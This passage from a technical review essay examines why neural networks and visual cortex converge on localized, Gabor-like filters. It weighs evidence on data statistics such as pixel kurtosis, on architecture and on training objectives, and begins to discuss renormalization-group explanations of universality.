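Their neuron computes $\hat y=\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$. It learns by gradient descent on the squared error to output 1 for images with long correlations and 0 for images with short ones. To average over the data, Lufkin and colleagues also assumed that, given the value of one pixel, the expected values of the others are proportional to it and their covariance does not depend on it. This is exactly true of Gaussian data, and also of data whose pixels are all +1 or −1. Finally, they assumed that no single weight dominates the sum. That holds for random starting weights but fails once the field is localized, so the result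 describes early training:

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma_1 w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w.$$

Here $\tau$ is the learning rate, and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the short-correlation and long-correlation classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma_1$ replaces each weight with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the square root removes the overall scale. The function $\varphi$, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, then acts on each entry separately.

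Doubling every weight leaves the first term unchanged and doubles the second. The second term therefore keeps the weights from growing without limit, and it depends only on pair correlations. Everything else about the data enters through the amplifier,

$$\varphi(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[X\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{X\,a}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)\right],$$

where $X$ is the brightness of one pixel in the long-correlation class and erf is the error function, another S-shaped curve. For Gaussian pixels with variance 1, the average works out to a straight line, $\varphi(a)=\sqrt{2/\pi}\,a$. For pixels that are always +1 or −1, it curves upwards:

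| Local average $a$ | $\varphi(a)$, Gaussian pixels | $\varphi(a)$, pixels of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The push on a neighbourhood's weights is proportional to their size when pixels are Gaussian, but increases more than proportionally when pixels take only two values, so a region whose weights start slightly larger increases its lead. Neighbouring weights grow together because the push depends on their average, while the second term keeps the other weights small.

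For other distributions with variance 1, expanding the amplifier for small $a$ gives

$$\varphi(a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left[a-\frac{\kappa-3}{6}\,a^3\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of a single pixel. Negative excess kurtosis bends the curve upwards and should produce localized fields. Positive excess kurtosis bends it downwards, which holds back the larger regions and should produce waves or flat fields. Near zero the sign is not decisive, because the curve can bend one way for small $a$ and the other way for large $a$.

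### Testing the prediction about kurtosis

Lufkin and colleagues tested this on three families of artificial data. The first was the one-dimensional Ising model, a chain of +1s and −1s in which neighbours tend to agree. Physicists use the model to study magnets, but here it only supplies two-valued data. Its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value, and the neuron learned a localized field. In 26 of 28 runs with different starting weights, the equation also predicted the exact pixel where the field would peak.

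The second family was Ingrosso and Goldt's, in which excess kurtosis falls from 0 to −2 as the gain increases. The third transforms Gaussian patterns and also allows positive excess kurtosis. In both, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. The two families gave very similar curves, and the results barely changed across 30 sets of starting weights.

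The prediction held fairly well for networks with ten hidden units. When the second layer was fixed, networks learned sharply localized fields from data with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and slow waves from data with an excess kurtosis of 3.28. When the second layer was also free to learn, networks learned a mixture of localized fields and waves from data with an excess kurtosis of −1.17.

These results give some support to both explanations of feature convergence. The statistics of the data determine the kind of feature, as the shared-constraints explanation predicts. Most details of the data and the starting weights don't affect whether the field is localized, and a fixed-point explanation requires this kind of insensitivity. However, the starting weights do determine where the field ends up, and Lufkin and colleagues derived their equation from ordinary gradient descent, without coarse-graining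 or rescaling.

Lufkin and colleagues' most surprising prediction is for elliptical data, in which the probability density is constant on ellipsoids. They proved that, under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices, the neuron's weights can only settle into a sinusoid. Whitening turns elliptical data into a round cloud, but the distances from the centre can follow almost any distribution, including one with very long tails. They tested the prediction on a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which every weighted sum of the pixels has infinite kurtosis, and the learned field matched a sinusoid to within 10%. The fields learned from two other elliptical distributions matched sinusoids to within about 4%, although one of these sinusoids was practically constant.

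This conflicts with the sparse-coding tradition of treating high kurtosis in a filter's outputs as the sign of a good localized filter. In elliptical data, outputs can have very high kurtosis without any localization. Lufkin and colleagues' theory instead requires the individual pixels to have negative kurtosis. An image made of uniform light and dark regions can meet both conditions. Its pixel values have two peaks, which can give them negative kurtosis, while an edge filter's outputs have high kurtosis because they are zero almost everywhere and large at the edges.

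The theories make different predictions for data whose pixels have positive excess kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues found that ICA learned localized filters from such data, with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, while their networks had learned only waves at 3.28. ICA responds to any departure from a Gaussian, whereas gradient descent on this task amplifies differences between regions only if the departure has the right sign. So the networks are not simply performing ICA by a different method.

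Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge found that a simple model of contrast fits natural image patches better than ICA does. Their model is elliptical, so the elliptical result implies that a neuron of this kind would learn waves from photographs if the model described them completely. The structure that localizes filters in photographs must therefore be something the contrast model leaves out, even though it may account for little of the total redundancy.

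### From artificial data to photographs

Lufkin and colleagues did not test their theory on natural images, and there is reason to doubt that it applies directly to them. In Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial task, the excess kurtosis of the localized units' outputs fell below zero as the fields formed, but it rose in the networks that Ricci and colleagues trained on photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt also note that fully connected networks do not normally develop local filters when trained to classify real images.

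Fully connected networks develop local receptive fields if most of their weights are removed in the right way. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2022 discovery by Pellegrini and Biroli. Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network, deletes the smallest 30% of its weights, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and trains again. After ten rounds, 2.8% of the weights remain. When the network learns from ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the surviving weights of many units form compact patches. Deleting the same number of weights all at once gives noisier patches, and deleting weights at random gives none.

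Redman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same mean and covariance as the photographs. The localized patches disappeared, so localization depends on higher-order statistics in real images too. They also calculated how deleting each weight would change the kurtosis of its unit's output. On average, the procedure removed weights just when their removal would make the outputs less Gaussian. For example, removing the eighth round's weights in any earlier round would have made the outputs more Gaussian.

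The kurtosis of these outputs was above 3, which Redman and colleagues contrast with the negative excess kurtosis in Lufkin and colleagues' theory. Part of this disagreement may not be real, because one figure describes a unit's outputs and the other describes its input pixels. A more serious problem is that pruning is itself a kind of efficiency constraint, which limits connections rather than activity, much as limits on wiring might in a brain. Random pruning failed, so having few connections is not sufficient for localization, but localization in an unpruned network would be stronger evidence.

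### Which accounts also explain orientation?

The work on localization so far does not explain orientation. A round blob is localized, but most simple cells in V1 respond to stripes. Lufkin and colleagues say they observed neither orientation nor phase selectivity, and most of their simulations used a one-dimensional ring, where orientation has no meaning. Redman and colleagues measured the width of the patches but did not test for orientation.

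A rule about gradients comes closer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that after training, the first-layer weights $W_1$ of a network $f$ satisfy

$$W_1^{T}W_1\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^{T}.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_p)$ lists how much the output changes when each pixel of training image $x_p$ changes slightly. The right-hand side, called the average gradient outer product, records which patterns of change affect the output most. According to the rule, the first layer amplifies those patterns. For instance, in a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, the weights grow around the eyes. The two sides of the rule had a correlation above 0.97 in four tasks with faces.

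Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. If $f(x)=h(W_1x)$, then $\nabla f=W_1^T\nabla h$, so the gradient is zero in any direction that $W_1$ maps to zero. The rule's substantive claim is that the later layers do not distort the pattern much.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) applied the rule to image patches. In AlexNet and other networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was above 0.9 for most layers. They also used the rule to learn features without training a neural network. They fitted a kernel machine, a predictor that compares whole images by a fixed measure of similarity, computed its average gradient outer product, used that matrix to reweight the image patches, and repeated the process. On photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of the matrix resembled edge detectors,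 and on two other datasets they often resembled Gabor filters at different orientations. The matrix learned from house numbers also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that edge detectors come from the task rather than a particular architecture, which favours the shared-constraints explanation.

This accounts for sensitivity to oriented patterns, but not for individual Gabor filters. For any rotation $R$, $(RW_1)^T(RW_1)=W_1^TW_1$, so the rule, like whitening, determines the filters only up to a rotation. The house-number experiment also used small patches, 3 by 3 or 7 by 7 pixels, and part of an ordinary wave looks like an edge on a patch that small. Finally, the rule depends on the gradients of a trained predictor, so we cannot use it to derive filters from image statistics alone.

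Nor is the rule exact. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in a linear network of $L$ layers with suitably balanced starting weights, $W_1^TW_1$ equals the $L$-th root of the average gradient outer product. For nonlinear networks they gave a simple counterexample. The function $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ needs only the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $W_1^TW_1$ is the identity. If the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants, the average gradient outer product is

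$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and no positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. Simon and colleagues describe the rule as heuristic and inexact but often strikingly accurate, with only partial theoretical explanations so far.

The one account here that derives whole Gabor-like filters starts from a rule for synapses. Poggio, Mutch and colleagues (2013), in *Does invariant recognition predict tuning of neurons in sensory cortex?*, used a version of Hebb's principle that a synapse strengthens when its input and the cell's output are active together. In Oja's form, the weights change by

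$$\dot w=\gamma\,u\,(v-u\,w),\qquad u=w^{T}v,$$

where $v$ is the input, $u$ is the output and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The term $uv$ strengthens synapses, and the term $-u^2w$ keeps them from growing without limit. The weights converge to the first principal component of the input, and inhibition between neighbouring cells can make them learn the next few.

For natural images, those components would be waves that extend across the whole image. Poggio and colleagues therefore built localization into the theory by assuming that each cell begins with a Gaussian spread of synapses, dense in the middle and sparse at the edges. The cell's input is the image multiplied by this Gaussian window, so the components become waves under a Gaussian envelope, which are approximately Gabor functions.

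It does explain orientation, through motion. If still images arrive in random order, the first component takes a random orientation and the next takes the perpendicular one. If an image instead moves horizontally and the cell receives roughly the image's rate of change over time, each wave in the image is multiplied by its horizontal frequency. This favours waves that vary horizontally, so the cell learns vertical stripes, at right angles to the motion.

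In simulations with 40 natural images and 19 window sizes, only the first three components stood out from the noise: an unmodulated blob, an odd filter and an even filter. Their width-to-wavelength ratios broadly matched those of simple cells in macaques, cats and mice, which range from about 0.3 to 0.75. The model also produced the blobs that Ringach had found missing from early sparse-coding models. But the theory predicts that odd filters are narrower than even ones relative to their wavelength, and the physiological data contradict this.

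This derivation uses only pair correlations. Higher-order statistics are needed if filters must become localized from the images alone, but a cell that starts with a local window can become Gabor-like without them. Poggio and colleagues expect that even the waves of spontaneous activity in the developing retina would produce similar tuning. A convolutional network also starts with local windows, so Gabor-like filters in its first layer do not by themselves show that it has learned from the higher-order structure of photographs.

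## Do the filters change when the data, architecture or objective changes?

Comparing filters across networks requires a measure of similarity, and looking at pictures of the weights is a poor one. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, proposed a better one for the first layer. They compute the principal components $u_i$ of the small image patches that the filters cover, then measure how strongly the layer's $K$ filters $w_k$ respond to each component:

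$$e_i=\sqrt{\frac{(w_1\cdot u_i)^2+\dots+(w_K\cdot u_i)^2}{K}}.$$

For photographs, the components are close to waves, so the energy profile (the list of values $e_i$) shows how sensitive the layer is to each spatial frequency. Two layers are similar on this measure if their profiles are highly correlated.

The profile measures which frequencies a layer passes on, but not whether its filters are localized. Rotating a set of filters into one another leaves the profile unchanged, just as whitened data stays white when rotated. A layer of Gabor functions can therefore have the same profile as a layer of waves that fill the whole patch.

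Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, a standard convolutional network, on two sets of small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on a set of faces (CelebA). Profiles from different random seeds had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Correlations between VGG11 and ResNet18, which has a different design, were 0.80 to 0.92. The trained layers were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, while the random starting weights were about equally sensitive to all frequencies.

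### Training on random labels

Networks learn similar frequency profiles from random labels and true ones. Chowers and Weiss gave every image a random label, which a network can still memorize, although no frequency should be especially useful for doing so. The resulting profiles had correlations of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.96 with those learned from the true labels. This suggests that networks don't favour intermediate frequencies because those are the best for recognizing objects, even though high frequencies contain a lot of noise and low ones depend on the lighting.

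In another test, deep VGG networks did about as well on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights as they did when every layer was trained. So these networks learn the same frequency preference each time, even though they can perform about as well without it.

This doesn't hold for every network. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) froze the first two layers of AlexNet at random weights. The network reached 42.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.4% when all layers were trained. The effect of random filters probably depends on how much of the input they discard. VGG11 has 64 first-layer filters for patches of only 27 numbers, so even random filters can preserve everything in the patch, whereas AlexNet has 96 filters for patches of 363 numbers.

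*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) partly explains why random labels produce consistent filters, with a proof for Gaussian data. Suppose the labels are random, the starting weights favour no direction, and the coordinates lie along the principal components of the data. Flipping the sign of coordinate $i$ then changes neither the distribution of the data nor that of the starting weights, and gradient descent acts the same way on the flipped problem. The distribution of trained weights must therefore have the same symmetry. For any other coordinate $j$, the average of $w_iw_j$ over many trained networks equals its own negative, so it must be zero. The covariance matrix of the weights therefore has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix of the data.

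The argument holds for any learning rate, number of classes or arrangement of later layers. Photographs are not Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues found close alignment on CIFAR-10 throughout training, with both real and random labels. They suggest that alignment occurs with real labels because a 3-by-3-pixel patch is nearly independent of what the photograph depicts.

This property of trained networks survives changes to many details because of a symmetry of the data. The proof doesn't rely on averaging out fine detail or approaching a fixed point. Insensitivity to seeds and learning rates is therefore poor evidence for a renormalization flow.

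The theorem doesn't determine the shape of any single filter. When Maennel and colleagues displayed a random selection of filters from 70 networks, the alignment was not visible in individual filters. It appeared only in the eigenvectors of the whole collection.

### Predicting the energy profile from the images

Chowers and Weiss also derived how strongly the filters respond to each component. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network without any nonlinearity, and assumed that the patches in an image are uncorrelated with one another and with the labels. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and ignoring a small contribution from the starting weights,

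$$e_i\;\propto\;\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of the patches along component $i$.

The four-pixel ring used earlier to explain whitening shows what this means. Its waves have variances of 2.25, 0.75 and 0.25. With $\eta=0.1$, the formula gives these sensitivities, scaled so that the largest in each column is 1:

| Waves around the ring | Variance | After 1 step | After 20 steps | In the limit |
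|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Early in training, the filters follow the strongest component, which in photographs has the lowest frequency. With unlimited training, sensitivity would become inversely proportional to $\lambda_i$, which would whiten the input. Training stops before whitening is complete, so the filters are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. Gradient descent therefore partly whitens the input, as in efficient coding, even though the network has no efficiency objective.

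The formula fits real, nonlinear networks well, with correlations of 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. Chowers and Weiss chose $t$ to give the best fit, which somewhat inflates these correlations, so their interventions are better evidence.

One intervention multiplied every CIFAR-10 patch by a constant along a single principal component, which changed that component's variance but not its relation to the labels. With the same change made to its variances, the formula still matched the profiles of networks trained on the altered images. The shared-constraints explanation predicts this kind of calculable shift.

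In another intervention, Chowers and Weiss changed the labels. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by average energy along one component and divided them into ten equal classes, so that a single frequency predicted the label. The correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero. The objective can therefore reshape the first layer. Ordinary object categories don't reshape it, because they are almost uncorrelated with any one component of a small patch.

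Because the formula contains only pair correlations, it also predicts that scrambling the phases of the photographs would leave the energy profile unchanged. This is compatible with Redman and colleagues' finding that localized patches disappear in pruned networks when Gaussian copies replace the photographs, because the energy profile doesn't measure localization.

### Comparing weights in deeper layers

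In *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) extended the comparison of weights to later layers. Each unit in a later layer has a small spatial filter for every channel in the previous layer, where a channel is the map of one filter's responses. Guth and Ménard pooled all the spatial filters in a layer of VGG-11 and calculated the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix.

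From the second layer onwards, the leading eigenvectors were much the same with filters of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Random labels distorted them slightly. The first layer behaved differently. Guth and Ménard then built a network whose only spatial filters were five of these eigenvectors and their negatives. They froze those filters and trained only the weights that mix channels, and the network recovered most of the original accuracy.

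Guth and Ménard describe the set of eigenvectors as universal, but some of the agreement may just reflect translation symmetry in the data. The principal components of translation-invariant data are always waves. If the weights roughly inherit that symmetry, very different datasets will give similar eigenvectors, and the information about each dataset will be in the eigenvalues. They found that the layers differ mainly in their eigenvalues, which is consistent with this explanation.

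The channel-mixing weights are harder to compare because their axes depend on the arbitrary arrangement of units in the previous layer. Guth and Ménard therefore first rotated one network's responses to match the other's as closely as possible. They then scored the similarity of the weight covariances on a scale where 0 is the score for a random rotation and 1 is the best that sampling noise allows. In networks trained on different photographs, the covariances were similar over several layers, but less so towards the output.

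Here the objective made a large difference. Two networks trained on different random labels resembled each other up to about the fifth layer, but a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2. Networks trained on random labels thus learn nearly the same spatial patterns as networks trained on true labels, but combine them differently. Guth and Ménard suggest that there may be universality classes that depend only on the amount of noise in the labels. They use the term descriptively and don't identify a flow or a fixed point.

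### One photograph

Asano and colleagues reduced the variety of the training data about as far as possible, to a single photograph of 2,560 by 1,920 pixels. They cropped, rescaled, rotated and flipped it and changed its colours to make 1.28 million training images. They then trained AlexNet by three self-supervised methods, which use tasks made from the images themselves instead of human labels. BiGAN learns to generate images and to recover the code that would generate a given image. RotNet predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. DeepCluster groups images by their features and learns to predict the groups.

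To judge each layer, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to recognize ImageNet categories. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training method | Source images | First layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 1,281,167 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| BiGAN | 1,281,167 | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| BiGAN | 1 | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| RotNet | 1,281,167 | 18.8 | 36.5 |
| RotNet | 1 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
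| DeepCluster | 1,281,167 | 18.0 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster | 1 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| None (random weights) | 0 | 11.6 | 14.1 |

For the first layer, training on one photograph worked as well as training on ImageNet, and self-supervision worked about as well as labels. The first-layer filters learned from one photograph were Gabor-like edge detectors and coloured blobs, closely resembling those from supervised training. In the fifth layer, both the labels and the number of images mattered a great deal.

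But one photograph gives a small filter many examples. An 11 by 11 filter fits into this one at about 4.9 million positions, and rescaling adds more. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Asano and colleagues trained a network on unaltered copies of one drawing, and its first layer was no better than random (57.9% against 57.8%). Rotation raised this to 61.4% and rescaling to 67.9%, slightly above a fully supervised network's 66.5%. The photograph has the edges, shading and texture of other photographs, and rescaling supplies them at many sizes. So the single-photograph experiment shows that early filters don't depend on seeing many kinds of object, but it barely changes the low-level statistics.

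The objective somewhat affected the filters. BiGAN produced many edge detectors, while DeepCluster produced many rather redundant point-like features. Their first layers still supported similar classification accuracy, so accuracy is evidently a weak guide to what the filters look like. When Asano and colleagues used the drawing instead of the photograph, RotNet and DeepCluster learned less crisp filters.

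### Synthetic images

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, used no photographs at all. They generated images from random processes and trained networks with a contrastive objective, which rewards similar outputs for two views of the same image and different outputs for different images. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, trained on 1.3 million images of each kind, the accuracies were:

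| Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5 |
| Places365 photographs | 55.6 |
| Images from an untrained generator with oriented filters | 38.1 |
| Noise with natural-looking spectrum, colours and wavelet statistics | 35.3 |
| Overlapping random circles, triangles and rectangles | 20.0 |
| None (random weights) | 4.4 |

Mixing four kinds of synthetic image gave 40.1%. A network can therefore learn useful features without real objects, though they help a lot. These figures measure the network's final features, and the first layer could be normal even when later layers are poor.

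The shapes in the last synthetic dataset overlap and hide one another, as objects do, which creates sharp edges and a spectrum like that of natural images. One version contained only upright squares, so it had no oblique edges. Baradad and colleagues generated the images that most strongly activated units in the third and fifth layers of a network trained on this version, and found only horizontal and vertical structure. This was a judgement by eye, but the features changed in the direction that the shared-constraints explanation predicts.

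Phase scrambling would be a cleaner test of higher-order statistics. Baradad and colleagues included a similar dataset, noise with a natural spectrum and random phases, but they measured how well its features transferred, not the shapes of the filters. The missing experiment is to train the same convolutional network on photographs and on phase-scrambled copies, then fit Gabor functions to both sets of filters. Sparse coding and ICA would not learn Gabor-like filters from the scrambled copies, but the network should if Poggio and colleagues are right that a local window and pair correlations are enough.

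### Kittens raised among stripes

Researchers have also restricted the orientations that animals see. In *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, Blakemore and Cooper (1970) kept kittens in the dark except for several hours a day in a tall cylinder painted with stripes. Some kittens saw only vertical stripes and others only horizontal ones, and a wide collar kept each kitten from seeing its own body. Blakemore and Cooper later recorded from V1 and found no cells that preferred orientations within 20 degrees of the missing one.

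Stryker and Sherk (1975) repeated the experiment with more precautions against biased sampling of cells. They could not reproduce the effect in kittens reared in cylinders, but they found one in kittens that had worn goggles showing vertical stripes to one eye and horizontal stripes to the other. This is possibly because goggles keep the stripes fixed relative to the eyes, whereas a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head. Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999) settled much of the dispute by imaging the cortical surface of kittens reared with stripes, which avoids sampling single cells. The cortex still responded to every orientation, but the orientation the kittens had seen occupied up to twice as much area as the one they had not.

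Experience shifts the distribution of preferred orientations in V1, but by less than the original report suggested. The comparison with networks is imperfect because a kitten has some orientation-selective cells before it sees anything, while a network's filters start as random numbers. Deprivation may also silence cells tuned to the missing orientation without retuning them.

### Changing the architecture

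*A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) shows the clearest effect of architecture. It proposes that cells in the retina have concentric receptive fields, while cells in V1 have oriented ones, because the optic nerve has few fibres and the retina must therefore compress the image.

They trained convolutional networks to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The first two layers represented the retina and the later ones the brain. They gave the second layer, the retina's output, 32, 4, 2 or 1 channels, and every other layer 32. To find each channel's receptive field, they measured how its output responded to small changes in a blank image. They trained ten networks for each design.

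With 32 channels, and therefore no bottleneck, the second layer had mostly oriented fields. With four or fewer channels, the second layer developed concentric fields and the third developed mostly oriented ones. When Lindsey and colleagues added another narrow layer to represent the relay station between eye and cortex, that layer also developed concentric fields, and the oriented fields appeared after it. Concentric fields also emerged when they restricted the number of neurons without restricting the number of filter types.

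The images and the objective were the same throughout, so the bottleneck must have caused the change. It determined whether a given layer had concentric or oriented fields, a larger effect on early filters than any choice of photographs has had in experiments so far. The first layer of these networks had no clear structure, so Gabor filters in the first layer should not be treated as inevitable.

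The number of later layers, which represented the brain, also affected the retinal output. With few later layers, the output was more nonlinear and separated the object categories better, whereas with many it was nearly linear and preserved more of the image. Lindsey and colleagues proposed that animals with small brains do more visual processing in the retina.

*Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* (Slapik, 2025) followed this up with colour images and two- to five-layer versions of LeNet5, a small network. Shallow networks again had more specialized first-layer features. Two-layer networks had higher output kurtosis than deeper ones, and a linear classifier could identify object categories from their first layer more accurately. This supports the effect of depth in a different architecture, though the paper didn't test whether a bottleneck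 produces concentric fields.

Vision transformers change the architecture more radically. They cut an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and apply one learned set of linear filters to every patch before comparing patches with one another. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2020), which introduced them, shows the leading principal components of these filters, which look like smooth waves and gradients. This is weak evidence that transformers learn Gabor functions, because the theorem of Maennel and colleagues gives a reason to expect such components from almost any learner, and the principal components of a set of filters need not look like the filters themselves.

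### Untrained networks and visual cortex

In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested whether architecture matters so much that training contributes little. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained fully connected, transformer and convolutional networks and greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer. They then fitted a linear map from those features to recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people looking at images.

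Wide convolutional networks predicted brain responses far better than the other two kinds. The best of them did nearly as well as a trained AlexNet in human early visual cortex, and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas. Their predictions became much worse when Kazemian and colleagues removed the nonlinearity, or shuffled the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points. The same networks were poor at classifying scenes.

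In *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, Leutengger (2026) reached a similar result by another method. He compared convolutional networks that had the same architecture but were trained by four different learning rules with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. He measured whether pairs of images that produce similar responses in the network also do so in the brain. At V1, untrained networks matched the brain as well as networks trained by backpropagation, the standard algorithm.

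Neither result implies that untrained filters look like V1 cells. With enough random local filters, a linear map can combine them into a Gabor function, so it can create features that training would otherwise have to find. Comparing pairs of images doesn't examine individual filters either. These experiments show that local filters and a simple nonlinearity account for much of the agreement between networks and V1 on such measures, so brain-prediction scores are weaker evidence that networks and brains have learned the same filters. Training matters more in later areas. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), trained networks explained 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones in a high-level area of human visual cortex.

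### Weighing the three factors

Ranking data, architecture and objective by a single number would be misleading, because the experiments changed them by very different amounts. For example, replacing true labels with random ones removes all information about objects from the labels, while replacing CIFAR-10 with CelebA only swaps one set of photographs for another.

The main confound in the evidence about data is that different image datasets share many statistics. In most natural images, the amplitude at spatial frequency $f$ is roughly proportional to $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ typically between 0.5 and 2. Nearly all image datasets also contain occluding objects with sharp boundaries. Even the synthetic images of Baradad and colleagues mostly follow the same law, because they designed many of them to do so. When filters stay the same after a change of dataset, it is usually because the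 statistics that matter to them stayed the same too. The experiments that altered those statistics directly, by amplifying one component or leaving out oblique edges, did change what the networks learned.

The objective has the weakest effect on the first layer, at least for natural tasks. This is partly because first-layer filters are small and object labels carry little information about small patches. Chowers and Weiss show with artificial labels that the effect doesn't have to be weak, and Guth and Ménard's comparison shows that it grows once networks combine information across channels.

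Architecture is harder to isolate because it also affects experiments on data and objectives, where small filters make the features localized from the start. Architecture also determines which layer to compare. In Lindsey and colleagues' networks, the bottleneck moved oriented filters one layer later, so an experimenter who looked only at the second layer would wrongly conclude that the bottleneck had eliminated them.

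These results are difficult for the fixed-point explanation because the details that matter don't form an obvious class. The number of channels in one layer changes the type of filter, but the total number of filters in VGG11's first layer hardly affects the energy profile. True and random labels are interchangeable in the first layer but lead to different weights in later layers. A shared-constraints explanation can account for each result separately, in terms of what information reaches the filter and how much the filter must compress, whereas a fixed-point explanation would have to derive them all from one renormalization-group flow.

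## What must a renormalization-group explanation of universality show?

Physicists use the renormalization group to explain why measurements on very different materials agree. In a closed kettle, liquid water and vapour can coexist at different densities. As the temperature rises, the densities approach each other, and at 647 K the difference vanishes. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide has one at 304 K. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses these two fluids to introduce the pattern. Just below its critical temperature $T_c$, each fluid follows

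$$\rho_{\text{liquid}}-\rho_{\text{vapour}}\;\propto\;\varepsilon^{\beta},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{T_c-T}{T_c},$$

with the same exponent $\beta$. So does a uniaxial magnet, in which atomic spins point one way or the other along a single axis. Its magnetization falls in proportion to $\varepsilon^\beta$ as it warms.

The correlation length $\xi$ is the distance over which fluctuations are related. Near the critical point it grows as $\xi\propto|\varepsilon|^{-\nu}$, where $\nu$ is a second exponent. For the three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of spins that each equal +1 or −1, *Short-time Critical Dynamics of the 3-Dimensional Ising Model* cites $\nu=0.6298$ and $\beta/\nu=0.518$, which gives $\beta=0.326$. So halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the density difference by about 20% and lengthens the correlations by about 55%.

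*Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* collects measurements on fluids, and *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists some on magnets:

| System | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Simple fluid, liquid to vapour | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| Mixture of two fluids | 0.327 ± 0.002 |
| The magnet U₃P₄ | 0.315 ± 0.015 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | 0.326 |

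The agreement is not perfect. For example, another measurement on a simple fluid gave 0.341 ± 0.002. But $\beta$ could have had other values, such as 1/8, as in the two-dimensional Ising model, or 1/2, as in mean-field theory, which neglects fluctuations.

### Coarse-graining and the flow

The Ising model assigns each arrangement of spins $\sigma_i$ an energy,

$$H=-J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}\sigma_i\sigma_j-h\sum_i\sigma_i,$$

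where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs, $J$ measures how strongly neighbours prefer to agree, and $h$ is an external magnetic field. Physicists call this function the Hamiltonian. A more realistic one would have further terms, for example for interactions between more distant spins.

Near the critical point, a magnet contains regions of up-spins inside regions of down-spins inside larger regions of up-spins, over a wide range of sizes. Leo Kadanoff's block-spin method uses this nesting. Batterman illustrates it with a flat grid of 81 spins divided into nine blocks of nine. Each block becomes a single spin that takes the majority direction. One then shrinks the new grid so that its spacing matches the old one, and looks for a Hamiltonian that describes the new spins. This Hamiltonian has the same kinds of terms as the original one, but with different strengths.

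Repeating these steps produces the renormalization flow through the space of Hamiltonians, and systems in the same universality class flow to the same fixed point, $K^*$.

To find out which differences matter, physicists linearize the procedure near the fixed point. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, writes the strengths of the terms as $K_j$ and their new values as $K'_i$:

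$$K'_i-K^*_i\;\approx\;\sum_j T_{ij}\,(K_j-K^*_j).$$

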